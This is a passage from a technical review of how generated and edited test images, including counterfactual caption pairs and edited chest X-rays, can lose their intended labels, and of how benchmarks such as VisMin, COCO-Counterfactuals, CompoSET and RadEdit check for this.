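Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to severity 1.5. It began to fall at 2.0, most steeply in fog, but remained above the accuracy on the real photographs. Fog was also the hardest condition among the photographs, but this agreement is weak evidence because there were only 24 fog photographs, and the interval for accuracy on them runs from about 43% to 79%.

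Dünkel and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on real photographs to other differences in OOD-CV, such as image quality, image size and noise, and they show photographs in which the object is partly hidden. This is plausible, but the generated weather may also be too easy. When they used CLIP to sort the photographs by type of weather, they marked 26% as unclear, whereas the same procedure was almost always right on the generated pictures. The generator seems to produce more obvious weather than most real photographs show, while keeping the object in full view.

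The comparison is fairly reassuring about label drift. An accuracy of 95% at severity 1.5 means that at most about 5% of the pictures had drifted, unless the classifier still assigned the intended label to some that had. But the comparison covers only ten common categories, and Dünkel and colleagues note that the adapters seemed more reliable for these, perhaps because such objects appeared more often in the generator's training data.

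Testing people on the same scale would separate drift from difficulty more directly. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested people and neural networks on ordinary image damage, from the original picture to full distortion, and found a larger gap between them than earlier tests had shown. For CNS-Bench, such a test would show the severity at which people can no longer name the object in each scene.

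## Label preservation in generated software tests for classifiers

CNS-Bench strengthens a shift in fixed steps and records where a classifier fails. Software testers often use a test input generator instead, a program that keeps changing a picture until the classifier fails. The generator starts from a seed, which is a picture with a known class that the classifier gets right. This method assumes that the changes preserve the class. If they don't, the generator may report a failure when the classifier has correctly identified the picture's new class.

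Label drift is a greater danger here than in ImageNet-D, which selected failures from a pool of finished pictures. A test input generator alters each picture to push the classifier towards a failure, and changing a 5 into an actual 6 is one of the surest ways to make a good classifier answer "6".

### Valid, but a different digit

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person can confidently assign it to a class in the classifier's domain. A picture of a car, for example, is invalid for an animal classifier. Label preservation is stricter because the class must also match the seed's. If a generator changes a 5 into a clear 1, the new image is still a valid digit, but the label 5 is wrong.

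Riccio and Tonella ran five generators, none of them based on diffusion, on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers cropped from photographs) and ImageNet. Every seed image showed the digit 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Two people from a pool of 220 judged each generated image, and Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity.

On SVHN, people accepted 90% of the pictures from a generator called Sinvad as valid, but only 9% of those valid pictures still showed the original digit, a 5. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of valid SVHN pictures kept their label. DLFuzz, another of the generators, adds barely visible noise, but only half of its valid SVHN pictures kept their label, compared with 99% on MNIST. Such faint noise can hardly change a digit, so some of the original house numbers were probably already hard to read, though nobody judged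 these seed images.

### What automatic validity checks miss

Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE) to compress and rebuild each image. A VAE rebuilds images poorly if they differ from its training data, so the validators reject an image when the rebuilt version differs too much from the original.

The validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But people accepted most of the pictures, and with the same averaging, a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88% of the time. Adding up the published counts shows where the errors are:

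| | DAIV | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures that people called invalid | 95 | 95 |
| Share of these that the validator rejected | 42% | 31% |
| Pictures that people called valid | 819 | 819 |
| Share of these that the validator rejected | 26% | 13% |

The validators rejected nothing on ImageNet. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns enough small details to reconstruct almost any picture, including an incoherent one.

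Like ImageNet-E's FID check, this check doesn't use the label, so a 5 that has become a clear 1 would pass. *XMutant* (2025), which presents another test generator, cites the agreement with people as a reason to use SelfOracle. It also has people say which digit they see, if any, so their answers measure both validity and label preservation. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) trains a validator on human judgements of validity, not of label preservation.

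### One search with three generators

In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search program with three image generators: a VAE, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and Stable Diffusion 1.5. A GAN learns to make pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. All three generators make a picture from a latent vector, a list of numbers that the search can change.

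The program begins with 25 variants of the seed's vector:

new vector = old vector + δ × random noise

It draws a picture from each and computes

fitness = probability of the seed's class − highest probability of any other class

A negative value means that the classifier's prediction has changed, so the search stops and returns that picture. Otherwise, the search keeps the ten vectors with the lowest values, combines pairs of them, adds more noise and tries again, for up to 250 rounds. The perturbation step δ starts at a ten-thousandth ("low") or a thousandth ("high") of the range of the generator's latent values and doubles after each round without improvement.

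Maryam and colleagues generated 100 seeds per generator for each of five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza". They discarded seeds that the classifier mislabelled. In all, 364 people judged the resulting failures, with two people judging each picture. The table gives the share of valid failures that kept the seed's label, with the counts in brackets.

| Task | Step | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
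|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Low | 100% (2 of 2) | 83% (5 of 6) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| MNIST | High | 49% (36 of 73) | 63% (42 of 67) | 34% (12 of 35) |
| SVHN | Low | 41% (7 of 17) | 45% (5 of 11) | 58% (15 of 26) |
| SVHN | High | 31% (8 of 26) | 50% (15 of 30) | 18% (4 of 22) |
| CIFAR-10 | Low | 29% (5 of 17) | 19% (4 of 21) | 62% (29 of 47) |
| CIFAR-10 | High | 33% (4 of 12) | 23% (5 of 22) | 69% (37 of 54) |
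| Teddy bear | Low | 82% (9 of 11) | 37% (23 of 63) | 49% (39 of 79) |
| Teddy bear | High | 64% (9 of 14) | 32% (23 of 71) | 56% (46 of 82) |
| Pizza | Low | 91% (21 of 23) | 47% (36 of 77) | 93% (65 of 70) |
| Pizza | High | 75% (15 of 20) | 51% (44 of 86) | 86% (63 of 73) |

The diffusion model's highest label preservation rate is 92.86%, for pizza at the low step. The GAN preserved a larger share of labels than the diffusion model on MNIST at both steps and on SVHN at the high step. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, simple pictures give the diffusion process too little information. The VAE's high rates for teddy bears are based on only 14 usable seeds. According to the article's text, diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts in its table are 37 and 5.

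These shares exclude invalid failures. The diffusion model produced 774 failures over the ten rows, and only 316 of them (41%) were valid and kept their label. On SVHN at the high step, only 4 of 95 did, so a tester who counted every failure as a fault would have been wrong about the other 91.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that a larger step harms validity or labels. The diffusion results on SVHN are an exception, with a fall from 58% to 18%. The step only sets where the search begins. A low step can double many times before the classifier fails, so a picture from a "low" run may end up as far from its seed as one from a "high" run. The overall finding therefore need not conflict with CNS-Bench, where label loss rose steeply with the strength of the shift.

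### Pizzas and teddy bears

At the high step, the diffusion model's label preservation is 70% across the two ImageNet classes combined, but one class is well above that figure and the other well below it.

| Diffusion model, high step | Teddy bear | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds the classifier got right | 87 | 73 |
| Failures found | 87 | 73 |
| Valid failures | 82 | 73 |
| Valid failures with the seed's label | 46 | 63 |
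| Share of seeds with a confirmed failure | 53% | 86% |

Before the human check, the classifier seems equally weak on both classes, because the search made it fail on every seed. After the check, pizza has far more confirmed failures than teddy bear. Applying the average of 70% to both classes would still make them look equally weak, overstating the failures for teddy bears and understating them for pizzas. The confirmed shares may still be too low, because the search stops at the first failure even if that image has lost its label.

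An average also depends on which classes it includes. Over all ten rows, diffusion preserved 62% of labels and the GAN 44%, although the GAN did better on MNIST. Two classes out of 1,000 are weak evidence about ImageNet as a whole, and Maryam and colleagues do not explain why labels were preserved so much less often for teddy bears than for pizzas. One possible reason is that slight changes can make a teddy bear look like a different stuffed toy, while a pizza with odd toppings is still a pizza.

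The search method matters as well as the class. Riccio and Tonella's comparison included a test generator that also made pizza images with BigGAN, the GAN that Maryam and colleagues used for ImageNet, but it changed values inside the network instead of the latent vector alone. All 20 of its failures were valid and still showed a pizza, compared with about half of the valid failures in Maryam and colleagues' study.

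### Judging the picture before and after the change

*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that searches for a small change in the layers of BigGAN that makes a classifier give a randomly chosen wrong answer, such as "goldfish" for a volcano. Changes in the early layers affect large features, such as the shape of a building, while changes in the late layers affect fine texture.

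Dunn and colleagues had five people judge whether each unperturbed picture showed the intended class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. If most of them accepted the picture, those who had accepted it judged the perturbed version in the same way.

**The first question filters out the generator's own failures.** For each combination of classifier and layers, the judges saw about 192 unperturbed pictures and rejected about 53 (28%), leaving between 95 and 161 pictures, with an average of 139. The classifier had already given every picture the judges saw its intended label, so a seed that passes the classifier under test may still not show its class. Some rejections may have come from judges who didn't know the class well, although they could open a web image search for it.

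**The second question checks the effect of the perturbation.** Because the judges have already accepted the original, a rejection suggests that the perturbation is responsible. Dunn and colleagues discard the rejected picture and record that the search found no suitable perturbation, so a lost label cannot add to the classifier's errors. They show how often this happened only as curves, which rise with the permitted size of the perturbation. They note that a cap on this size can replace the judges, but that some labels will then be wrong and the test will be narrower.

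A study that asks only about the final picture cannot separate the two errors. Suppose that 144 of 200 seeds show their class, and that the search destroys the class in a quarter of those:

share still valid = 144/200 × 3/4 = 54%

Of the seeds, 28% had the wrong label before the search began, and the search changed the class in 25% of the rest. Together, these errors left 46% of the final images mislabeled, so checking only those images would overstate how many labels the search ruined. The first error calls for better seeds and the second for a more cautious search.

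The second question may be somewhat lenient because the judges can compare the picture with an easier version, as they sometimes can in CNS-Bench, and those who had doubts about it no longer vote.

Maryam and colleagues did not test whether labels survive a null edit, which would have been especially useful for their diffusion model. They generated its seed images with a guidance scale of 3.5 but the perturbed images with 1.4, so the prompt had less influence once the search began. This change alone could cause part of the label loss. A null edit would redraw each seed at 1.4 without added noise, and people could then judge whether the label survived before the search starts.

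### Newer generators

The most direct follow-up, *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026), presents HyNeA, a program that attaches a second network to an unchanged diffusion model. For each picture, HyNeA adjusts the second network to move the classifier closer to a chosen wrong answer while keeping the pixels close to those of the starting picture. On ImageNet, it needed about 25 classifier evaluations per failure, compared with several hundred for the diffusion generator of Maryam and colleagues.

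People judged whether the labelled class was present in the finished pictures:

| Generator | Classes | Label preserved | Raters unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA (diffusion) | 10 | 78.7% | 2.5% |
| Maryam and colleagues' (diffusion) | 2 | 46.3% | 7.5% |
| Mimicry (GAN) | 10 | 28.7% | 7.5% |

HyNeA's lead over Mimicry is large and covers the same ten classes. The comparison with the older diffusion generator is much weaker. That generator's 46.3% comes from only four pictures, one pizza and one teddy bear in each of two batches, while HyNeA's average also includes eight classes that the older generator cannot draw. A fairer comparison would use only pizza and teddy bear, but Weissl and colleagues do not give separate figures for those classes.

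HyNeA's figure may be too high for some classes. Three of the ten classes are sharks and two are rays, and in every failure the classifier's final prediction was one of the two classes it had scored highest at the start. If HyNeA gave a tiger shark the features of a great white, many raters would still see a tiger shark. Agreement among the 20 raters was only fair (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They saw only the finished pictures, so some of the remaining 21% may have been wrong before HyNeA changed anything.

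Keeping the search near typical pictures is another way to protect labels. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) does this with a truncation setting, where 1.0 means no restriction. On MNIST, the share of generated tests that passed human validation rose from 44% (11 of 25) at 1.0 to 80% at 0.6. With 25 pictures, the 95% interval for the 44% figure is about 27% to 63%. The restriction probably also makes the tests less varied, which matters when looking for unusual failures.

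Human checks are still the usual safeguard, but the checkers are not always independent. *RBT4DNN* (2025) uses FLUX to generate pictures from written requirements, and its co-authors judged random samples because they had no precise specification to check the pictures against. People who know what a picture is supposed to show may recognise it more readily than people who don't.

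## Edited images checked against captions (COCO-Counterfactuals and VisMin)

A caption describes more details of a picture than a class name does, so an edit can make the caption wrong in more ways. Some benchmarks for vision-language models use captions as labels for pairs of nearly identical pictures, such as a red cup on a table and a blue cup on the same table. The two captions differ by only a word or two, and the model has to match each picture to its caption.

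Editing the red cup can have several results:

| Edited picture | Fits "a red cup on a table" | Fits "a blue cup on a table" |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is blue | no | yes |
| The cup is still red | yes | no |
| A blue cup stands beside the red one | yes | yes |
| The cup has become a blue bowl | no | no |

Only the blue cup gives a fair test. The other three results are label drift, because the pictures no longer match the answer key.

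To score a pair, call the original caption and picture c₁ and i₁, the edited ones c₂ and i₂, and the model's similarity between a caption and a picture s(c, i). The model passes the text test if each picture matches its own caption better than the other caption:

s(c₁, i₁) > s(c₂, i₁) and s(c₂, i₂) > s(c₁, i₂)

A model passes the image test if each caption matches its own picture better than the other picture, and earns the group score if it also passes the text test. Random scores pass each test 25% of the time. For the group score, both correct pairings must outscore both wrong ones. Delisle and Perona (2026) point out in *CompoSET* that this holds for 4 of the 24 possible orders of four scores, or one in six.

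A model that scores the same caption higher for both images always fails the text test. Models are likely to do this when an edit has changed nothing, so such pairs tend to score zero rather than the one in six expected by chance.

### Changing one noun (COCO-Counterfactuals)

*COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) starts from 25,014 human-written captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. A language model generates ten replacements for each noun in a caption. The program keeps new captions whose similarity to the original is between 0.8 and 0.91, where 1 is the maximum, then picks the one that another language model scores as most natural. In one example, a child's "remote" becomes a "toy".

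Stable Diffusion generates both pictures from the captions, without using the photographs, so either picture can drift. It uses the prompt-to-prompt method, as LANCE does. For each pair of captions, it generates 100 pairs of pictures, and the two pictures in each pair share attention maps for anywhere from 10% to 90% of the steps. The program discards a pair if either picture has a CLIP similarity below 0.2 to its caption, or if the two pictures have a similarity below 0.7 to each other. It keeps the remaining pair with the highest directional similarity.

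The caption stage removed only 2% of the captions, and the CLIP thresholds removed 29% of the remaining caption pairs. The final set has 17,410 image pairs, or 34,820 images. The program rejected more than 99% of the 2.45 million image pairs it generated.

Le and colleagues then had professional annotators view each of the 34,820 pictures with both captions and choose the caption that described it best, or "both" or "neither". Three people judged each picture in a tenth of the set, with strong agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.74), and one person judged each of the others.

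| Picture drawn from | Own caption | Other caption | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original caption | 79.10% | 8.16% | 10.18% | 2.56% |
| Changed caption | 67.27% | 18.43% | 10.74% | 3.56% |
| All | 73.18% | 13.30% | 10.46% | 3.06% |

Rejecting 99% of the candidates still left more than a quarter of the pictures without a clear match to their own caption. Le and colleagues suggest that the changed pictures do worse because the shared attention maps tie them to the original picture. This would also explain why annotators so often chose the original caption for them.

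A matching test requires both pictures in a pair to match their captions. The published figures are for single pictures, but they imply that both pictures matched in 46% to 67% of pairs, depending on how often the failures fell in the same pair.

### What counted as a failure

Le and colleagues examined 100 of the failures. In 27 the generator had left out a subject or object, and in 23 it had missed a finer detail. Another 15 had captions that overlapped in meaning, such as "kids" and "girls", and 15 were mistakes by the annotators. If 15% of all failures were annotator mistakes, the share of failed pictures would fall from 26.8% to about 23%. But nobody re-examined the pictures that passed, and annotators may have passed some by mistake.

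The annotators' question also did not test details that both captions share. In one example, both captions describe a cat walking past an eating tray, one in a kitchen and the other in a field. Neither picture shows a tray, so neither caption is fully true, but an annotator can still choose "kitchen" or "field" correctly.

Annotators failed most often on pictures where the edit changed a noun for a person. They failed to match 1,864 of these 4,117 pictures (45%) to their captions, compared with about 24% of the other pictures. The most common failures were changes from "woman" to "girl" and from "man" to "boy". These edits would be hard to check even with a perfect generator, because a picture of a young adult can fit both words.

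For Flava, a vision-language model, removing the failed pictures eliminated most of the drop in score from COCO photographs on one search task but little of it on another. When searching for the picture that fits a caption, Flava ranked the right one first 37.8% of the time on the full set and 43.4% on the matched pictures, compared with about 45% for photographs. When searching for the caption that fits a picture, its score rose from 21.3% to 26.1%, compared with about 49% for photographs. The matched set is also smaller, which makes any search easier, so label drift probably explains less of the drop than these gains suggest.

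The check took 218 hours and cost $1,069, or about 2.6 cents per judgement. It may be unnecessary for training data, since Le and colleagues found that leaving out the pictures that failed it made almost no difference to a CLIP model trained on the set.

### Four rounds of human checks (VisMin)

*VisMin* (Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024) covers more kinds of change, and its benchmark includes only checked pairs. Of the 2,084 samples, 579 change an object, 294 an attribute, 589 a count and 622 a spatial relation.

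For edits to objects and attributes, the program starts from a COCO photograph and its caption. A language model suggests edits such as "change dog to doll" and writes the new caption. The same model then checks that each edit is visible, plausible and limited to one thing, which removes 40% of the suggestions. Next, the program masks the dog, and a diffusion model paints a doll in its place.

Counts and positions are harder to edit this way, so the language model first describes a scene and specifies a box for each object, and a generator draws it. To change the count, the program erases objects. To change a spatial relation, it cuts out two objects, swaps their positions, and uses another generator to blend them into the image.

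A question-answering filter then checks the pictures. A language model writes questions from the caption and the edit, and LLaVA 7B, a vision-language model, answers them from the picture. The answers must show that the new caption applies and that the old one no longer does. For object and attribute edits, some questions concern only the edited region and others check the background. This stage removes 75% of the pictures. Awal and colleagues don't report separate losses for each type of change at either automatic stage.

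Mechanical Turk workers checked what remained, in four steps. At least four of five workers had to agree at each step. The table shows the share rejected on each question.

| Step and question | Object | Attribute | Count | Spatial relation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the picture look natural? | 36% | 20% | 59% | 78% | 63% |
| 1. Does the caption make sense? | 16% | 21% | 25% | 30% | 26% |
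| 1. Does the picture match the caption? | 17% | 11% | 48% | 35% | 35% |
| 2. Does the picture show the edit and no other change? | 19% | 21% | 19% | 22% | 20% |
| 3. Does the instruction change only one thing? | 19% | 14% | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 4. Does the new caption follow the instruction? | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 4. Is the type of change correct? | 5% | 9% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

Only 26% of the generated pictures passed all three questions of step 1. If each later rate applies to the pictures accepted by the previous step, then of every 100 generated pictures, 25 passed the automatic filter, about 6 or 7 passed step 1, and roughly 4 passed the remaining steps.

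Most of these rejections are not label drift, because a clumsily pasted cup can look unnatural and still be to the left of the plate. The matching question in step 1 comes closer to measuring drift, and its results suggest that the automatic filter misses many mismatches. Even after LLaVA's answers had confirmed the captions, workers rejected the match for 48% of the count pictures and 35% of the spatial ones.

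The four-of-five rule makes all these rates somewhat higher than the true fault rates. If each worker independently accepted a valid item 90% of the time, the rule would reject 8% of valid items on each question, and about 45% over all seven. The rule would discard many valid items, but it is fairly safe against accepting faulty ones. If each worker had a 20% chance of wrongly accepting an item, that item would pass a question less than 1% of the time.

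Awal and colleagues also gave the finished test to people, whose group scores were 83% for objects, 77% for attributes, 76% for spatial relations and 86% for counts. GPT-4o scored 93% on the object pairs, so at most about 7% of those pairs can lack a right answer, unless it guessed some correctly. Its score of 47% on spatial relations is too low to set a useful limit.

People could answer "both" or "none" in this test too, and those answers are direct evidence about drift. When at least three of five people gave one of those answers, Awal and colleagues used a random choice instead so that the scores would be comparable with the models'. They do not report how often this happened.

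### A blue cup without a handle

The two protocols differ most when the requested change succeeds but something else changes as well. Take the red cup again, and suppose that the generator turns it blue and also removes its handle. (COCO-Counterfactuals changes only nouns, but its checks would work the same way on a colour.)

The pair would probably pass the CLIP thresholds, since both pictures match their captions and resemble each other. The missing handle would lower the directional similarity slightly. If the colour change alone scores 0.30, and the missing handle adds a change half as large in a direction unrelated to the captions, the score becomes 0.30 / √(1 + 0.5²), or about 0.27. The program might then select another of the 100 candidates if one scores higher. The annotator sees only the picture of the blue cup and chooses "a blue cup on a table", so the pair counts as correct.

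In VisMin, the automatic questions might miss the handle too, because the cup is blue and the background is unchanged. The cup also passes step 1, because it looks natural and matches its caption. But in step 2, five workers judge whether anything besides the colour has changed, and any two of them can reject the pair. The pair would be rejected 47% of the time if each worker had a 30% chance of noticing the handle, and 81% of the time if each had a 50% chance.

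As long as people still see a cup, the missing handle is a confounding shift and the captions remain correct. If the captions said "a cup with a handle", the picture would fit neither. It could still pass the COCO-Counterfactuals check, since an annotator asked for the best description might choose "a blue cup with a handle" because the colour matches.

### When the filter's model takes the test

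Directional similarity has a close connection to the matching test. If all vectors have length 1, its numerator is

ΔI · ΔT = [s(c₁, i₁) + s(c₂, i₂)] − [s(c₁, i₂) + s(c₂, i₁)]

The numerator of directional similarity is the total similarity of the correct image-caption pairings minus the total for the wrong ones. A model can earn the group score only if this difference is positive. Choosing the candidate with the highest directional similarity therefore favours pairs that the same CLIP model will match correctly.

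CLIP's results on COCO-Counterfactuals fit this. Given a caption, CLIP ranked the right image among its top five results 7% more often than it did with COCO photographs. Flava did so 12% less often, and BridgeTower, another vision-language model, 35% less often. Le and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its role in selecting the images and leave CLIP out of their main retrieval results, but they include it in a comparison of matching scores, where it has the same advantage.

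VisMin may have a similar problem with LLaVA. A 7B version of LLaVA 1.6 scored 91.8% on the text test for spatial relations, ahead of GPT-4o (89.1%), the human workers (81.7%) and every other model. Each question in the text test is about a single picture, much like the questions used in the filter. LLaVA scored 7.8% on the image test, which requires comparing two pictures. It may simply be good at questions about one picture, but the filter had also removed pictures on which a LLaVA model gave the wrong answers. Awal and colleagues do not mention this overlap among the paper's limitations.

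Later human review can't restore valid pictures that the filter removed. Testing LLaVA on the valid pictures among a few hundred rejected ones would measure the effect of removing them.

### Rejection rates in 2026

Some newer projects rely on a model for the whole check. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* describes a 2026 set of 2,959 edited pairs for training and analysis. A vision-language model accepts a pair if the answer to a question changes and the rest of the scene does not. The model's instructions allow a score of 0.75 out of 1 for an edit with "minor imperfections", which might well include the missing handle.

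*DreamRealm* (2026) edits pictures so that a chosen answer to a question becomes correct. In its strict mode, a model answers the question from the edited picture without seeing the chosen answer, and people then approve or reject the result.

*RePair* (2026) estimates how many invalid pairs remain after automatic selection. Annotators rechecked 800 edited pairs that had passed selection and found 92.5% valid. For the pairs with an edited picture, the rates were 92% and 87% on the two source datasets. These pairs are for training, where invalid pairs matter less than in a benchmark.

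The CompoSET benchmark has the most complete figures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the scenes and captions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generates and edits the images. One of the benchmark's two authors reviewed every edit for changed object counts, changes to unrelated objects, mismatches between image and caption, and ambiguous captions. The review removed 511 of 2,287 edits (22%). Removal rates were highest for adding or removing an object (41%), swapping two objects' materials (35%) and changing transparency (31%).

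This rejection rate is much lower than VisMin's, probably in part because of better generators. But VisMin also rejected pictures for looking unnatural and required four of five people to agree. Its step 2, which checks for unrequested changes, rejected 20%, but earlier stages had already removed most of the pictures.

After the review, Delisle and Perona had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unrequested changes in 300 pairs and checked each report by hand. They confirmed two, or 0.67% of the pairs (95% interval about 0.2% to 2.4%). The true rate could be higher, because nobody manually checked the pairs in which Gemini found nothing, and a model from the same family had generated the images.

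Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also tested, on 200 of the pairs, and had a group score of 42.5%, far above Gemini 2.5 Flash (12.0%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.0%). It may have scored higher because it wrote the captions, but it is also a stronger model than the other two. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no obvious advantage from being related to the image generator.

All 22 CLIP-type models scored below one in six, and the best scored 13.9%. When two objects swapped colours, 21 of the 22 scored 5.8% or less, which Delisle and Perona interpret as a systematic preference for the wrong arrangement. A fixed preference for one caption would also produce such scores. Label drift is a much less likely explanation, because even if 5% of the pairs were wrong, that could lower a score of 14% by less than one point.

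## Editing chest X-rays without changing the diagnosis (RadEdit)

Paid workers without medical training can check whether a cup is blue, but they can't catch label drift in edited medical images, because few people can tell from an X-ray whether a lung has partly collapsed. The risk of drift is also higher in medical images, because diseases and their treatments often appear together, and a generator learns these combinations from its training images.

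One good example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that removes the air, so in some collections few X-rays show a drain without a pneumothorax. A tester might ask a generator to remove the drain and keep the label "pneumothorax", but the label is wrong if the generator removes the pneumothorax too.

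The opposite edit, removing the pneumothorax, may also remove the drain. The new label "no pneumothorax" is then correct, but the image no longer tests whether a classifier mistakes drains for disease. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports this failure in existing editing methods and presents a method to prevent it.

### Two masks and a region free to change

RadEdit uses a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays from three collections. Each X-ray was paired with either the summary from its radiology report or a list of findings. An autoencoder compresses each 512 by 512 pixel X-ray to a 64 by 64 grid, and all editing happens on this grid.

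To edit an X-ray, RadEdit begins with an inversion that records a noisy version of the original for every denoising step. It then runs the generator forwards with two masks. The edit mask marks what should change, such as the pneumothorax, and the keep mask marks what must not, such as the drain. At each step the program computes

noise estimate = edit mask × guided estimate + (1 − edit mask) × estimate with empty text

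next image = keep mask × recorded original + (1 − keep mask) × new image

The guided estimate follows a prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process", a common description of a normal X-ray. Its guidance scale is set to 15, twice Stable Diffusion's default, to remove the disease completely. Because the prompt has no direct effect outside the edit mask, this strong guidance should leave the rest of the image mostly unchanged.

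RadEdit's two masks do not have to cover the whole X-ray. The generator redraws any area outside both masks without a prompt, so that area can adjust to the edit. ImageNet-E's single mask leaves no such area. Where RadEdit's masks overlap, the keep mask takes precedence because the program applies it last.

### What other editing methods lost

Pérez-García and colleagues compared RadEdit with LANCE, which uses only a prompt, and with DiffEdit, which predicts its own edit mask from the difference between two prompts. They wrote LANCE's prompts by hand instead of generating them with its language model.

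When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE to remove a pneumothorax, the chest drain disappeared too and the contrast fell. In another X-ray, most of the drain stayed, but the edit did not properly remove the pneumothorax, which came to look like a wire. The heart, abdomen and arms also changed, so the original and edited X-rays might have shown different patients. Removing signs of COVID-19 erased the marker showing left and right. They suggest that some of this damage occurred because the X-rays came from collections not used to train the generator, so it made them look more like its training images.

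DiffEdit confines its changes to a mask, but the masks it predicted often missed part of the pneumothorax and included the drain. Their Dice score, a measure of overlap that is 100 for identical areas, was 18.4 against the hand-drawn masks. Even with hand-drawn masks, DiffEdit could change nothing outside the mask, so a white patch that should have hidden the edge of the heart stopped short of it and left a visible gap.

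To compare its method numerically with LANCE, RadEdit added pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) to healthy X-rays and used a segmentation model to outline the lungs. If an edit moves the edge of a lung, the model's outline should no longer match the original one.

| Edited with | Dice score against the original outline |
|---|---|
| No edit | 95.5 |
| LANCE, its best overlap | 80.1 |
| RadEdit with the older inversion method | 86.2 |
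| RadEdit | 93.9 |

With the same newer inversion method, LANCE scores 80.1 and RadEdit scores 93.9, so most of the improvement, almost 14 points, comes from RadEdit's use of masks. Replacing the older method, DDIM inversion, with the newer one adds about 8 points for RadEdit and only about 1 for LANCE. DDIM inversion can move structures unrelated to the edit.

### Two tests of classifiers

In the first stress test, all X-rays with COVID-19 came from one collection (BIMCV) and all those without it came from another (MIMIC-CXR). A ResNet-50 trained on this mixture could learn to recognise the collection instead of the disease. To test for this, Pérez-García and colleagues removed the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV images and kept everything else. The edit mask covered the boxes that BIMCV provides around those signs, and the keep mask covered the rest of the image. After filtering, 2,774 edited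 images remained, all labelled negative.

The second test used CANDID-PTX, where only 1% of the X-rays show a drain without a pneumothorax. Its test set contains 16 such images. Removing the pneumothorax from images that showed both produced 628 more (the results table lists 629). The classifier was again a ResNet-50.

Each test also included a stronger model. The COVID-19 one was a ResNet-50 whose positive and negative training images came from the same source. The pneumothorax one was an EfficientNet U-Net trained on a different collection to both detect and outline the disease.

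| Test | Model | Accuracy on real X-rays | Accuracy on edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Weak | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Strong | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Weak | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Strong | 93.7% | 81.7% |

Label drift here means that an edit left the disease in place while the label changed to negative, so a classifier that still detects the disease is marked wrong. Even if every edited image that the strong models called positive still showed the disease, the weak models' accuracy on the remaining images would be at most about 7% for COVID-19 and 22% for pneumothorax. Failed edits are therefore very unlikely to explain the collapse in the weak models' accuracy, unless the strong models missed a lot of remaining disease.

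Pérez-García and colleagues also use the strong models to argue that editing artifacts did not cause the drop. The argument is reasonable but less direct than a null edit, which they do not report. The strong model's accuracies on the real and edited COVID-19 sets are close but not directly comparable, because the real set contains both sick and healthy patients, while the edited set is entirely negative, so only false alarms count as errors. For pneumothorax, the strong model's 12-point drop could come from the drains, as Pérez-García and colleagues suggest, or from edits that left some of the disease in the image.

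The test split of BIMCV contains only 384 COVID-19-positive X-rays, so the 2,774 edited images must include either several versions of the same X-ray or images on which the classifiers had trained. If they include training images, a classifier might partly recognise an X-ray and repeat the positive label it had learned for it. This recognition probably explains only a small part of the result, because the strong model had also trained on positive images from BIMCV and still classified 76% of the edits as negative.

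### A test of lung outlines

The third test added findings to mostly healthy X-rays and measured how well two EfficientNet U-Nets outlined the lungs. One model had trained on 911 images of mainly healthy patients (MIMIC-Seg), and the other on 169,206 images with many kinds of disease (CheXmask). One of the added findings was consolidation, an area that looks white because fluid or tissue fills the air spaces. The table gives Dice scores.

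| Added finding | Edited images | Model trained on the small set | Model trained on the large set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Edema | 787 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker | 744 | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation | 1,577 | 85.9 | 88.1 |

In this test the label is the original lung outline. Edits to both lungs used no keep mask, so only the edit mask could hold the outline in place. On the pacemaker and consolidation edits, the model trained on the large set lost about two thirds as many points as the other model. Both findings can hide the edge of a lung, so much of the loss shared by the two models may come from real difficulty, but a shifted outline would also lower both scores.

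### The score that discards failed edits

RadEdit filters its edits by directional similarity, as LANCE does, but computes the score with BioViL-T, a model trained on chest X-rays and radiology reports, instead of CLIP. It discards edits that score below 0.2, the same threshold LANCE uses. Pérez-García and colleagues found that the filter removes poor edits and also finds original images that don't match their descriptions. They do not report how many edits it removed.

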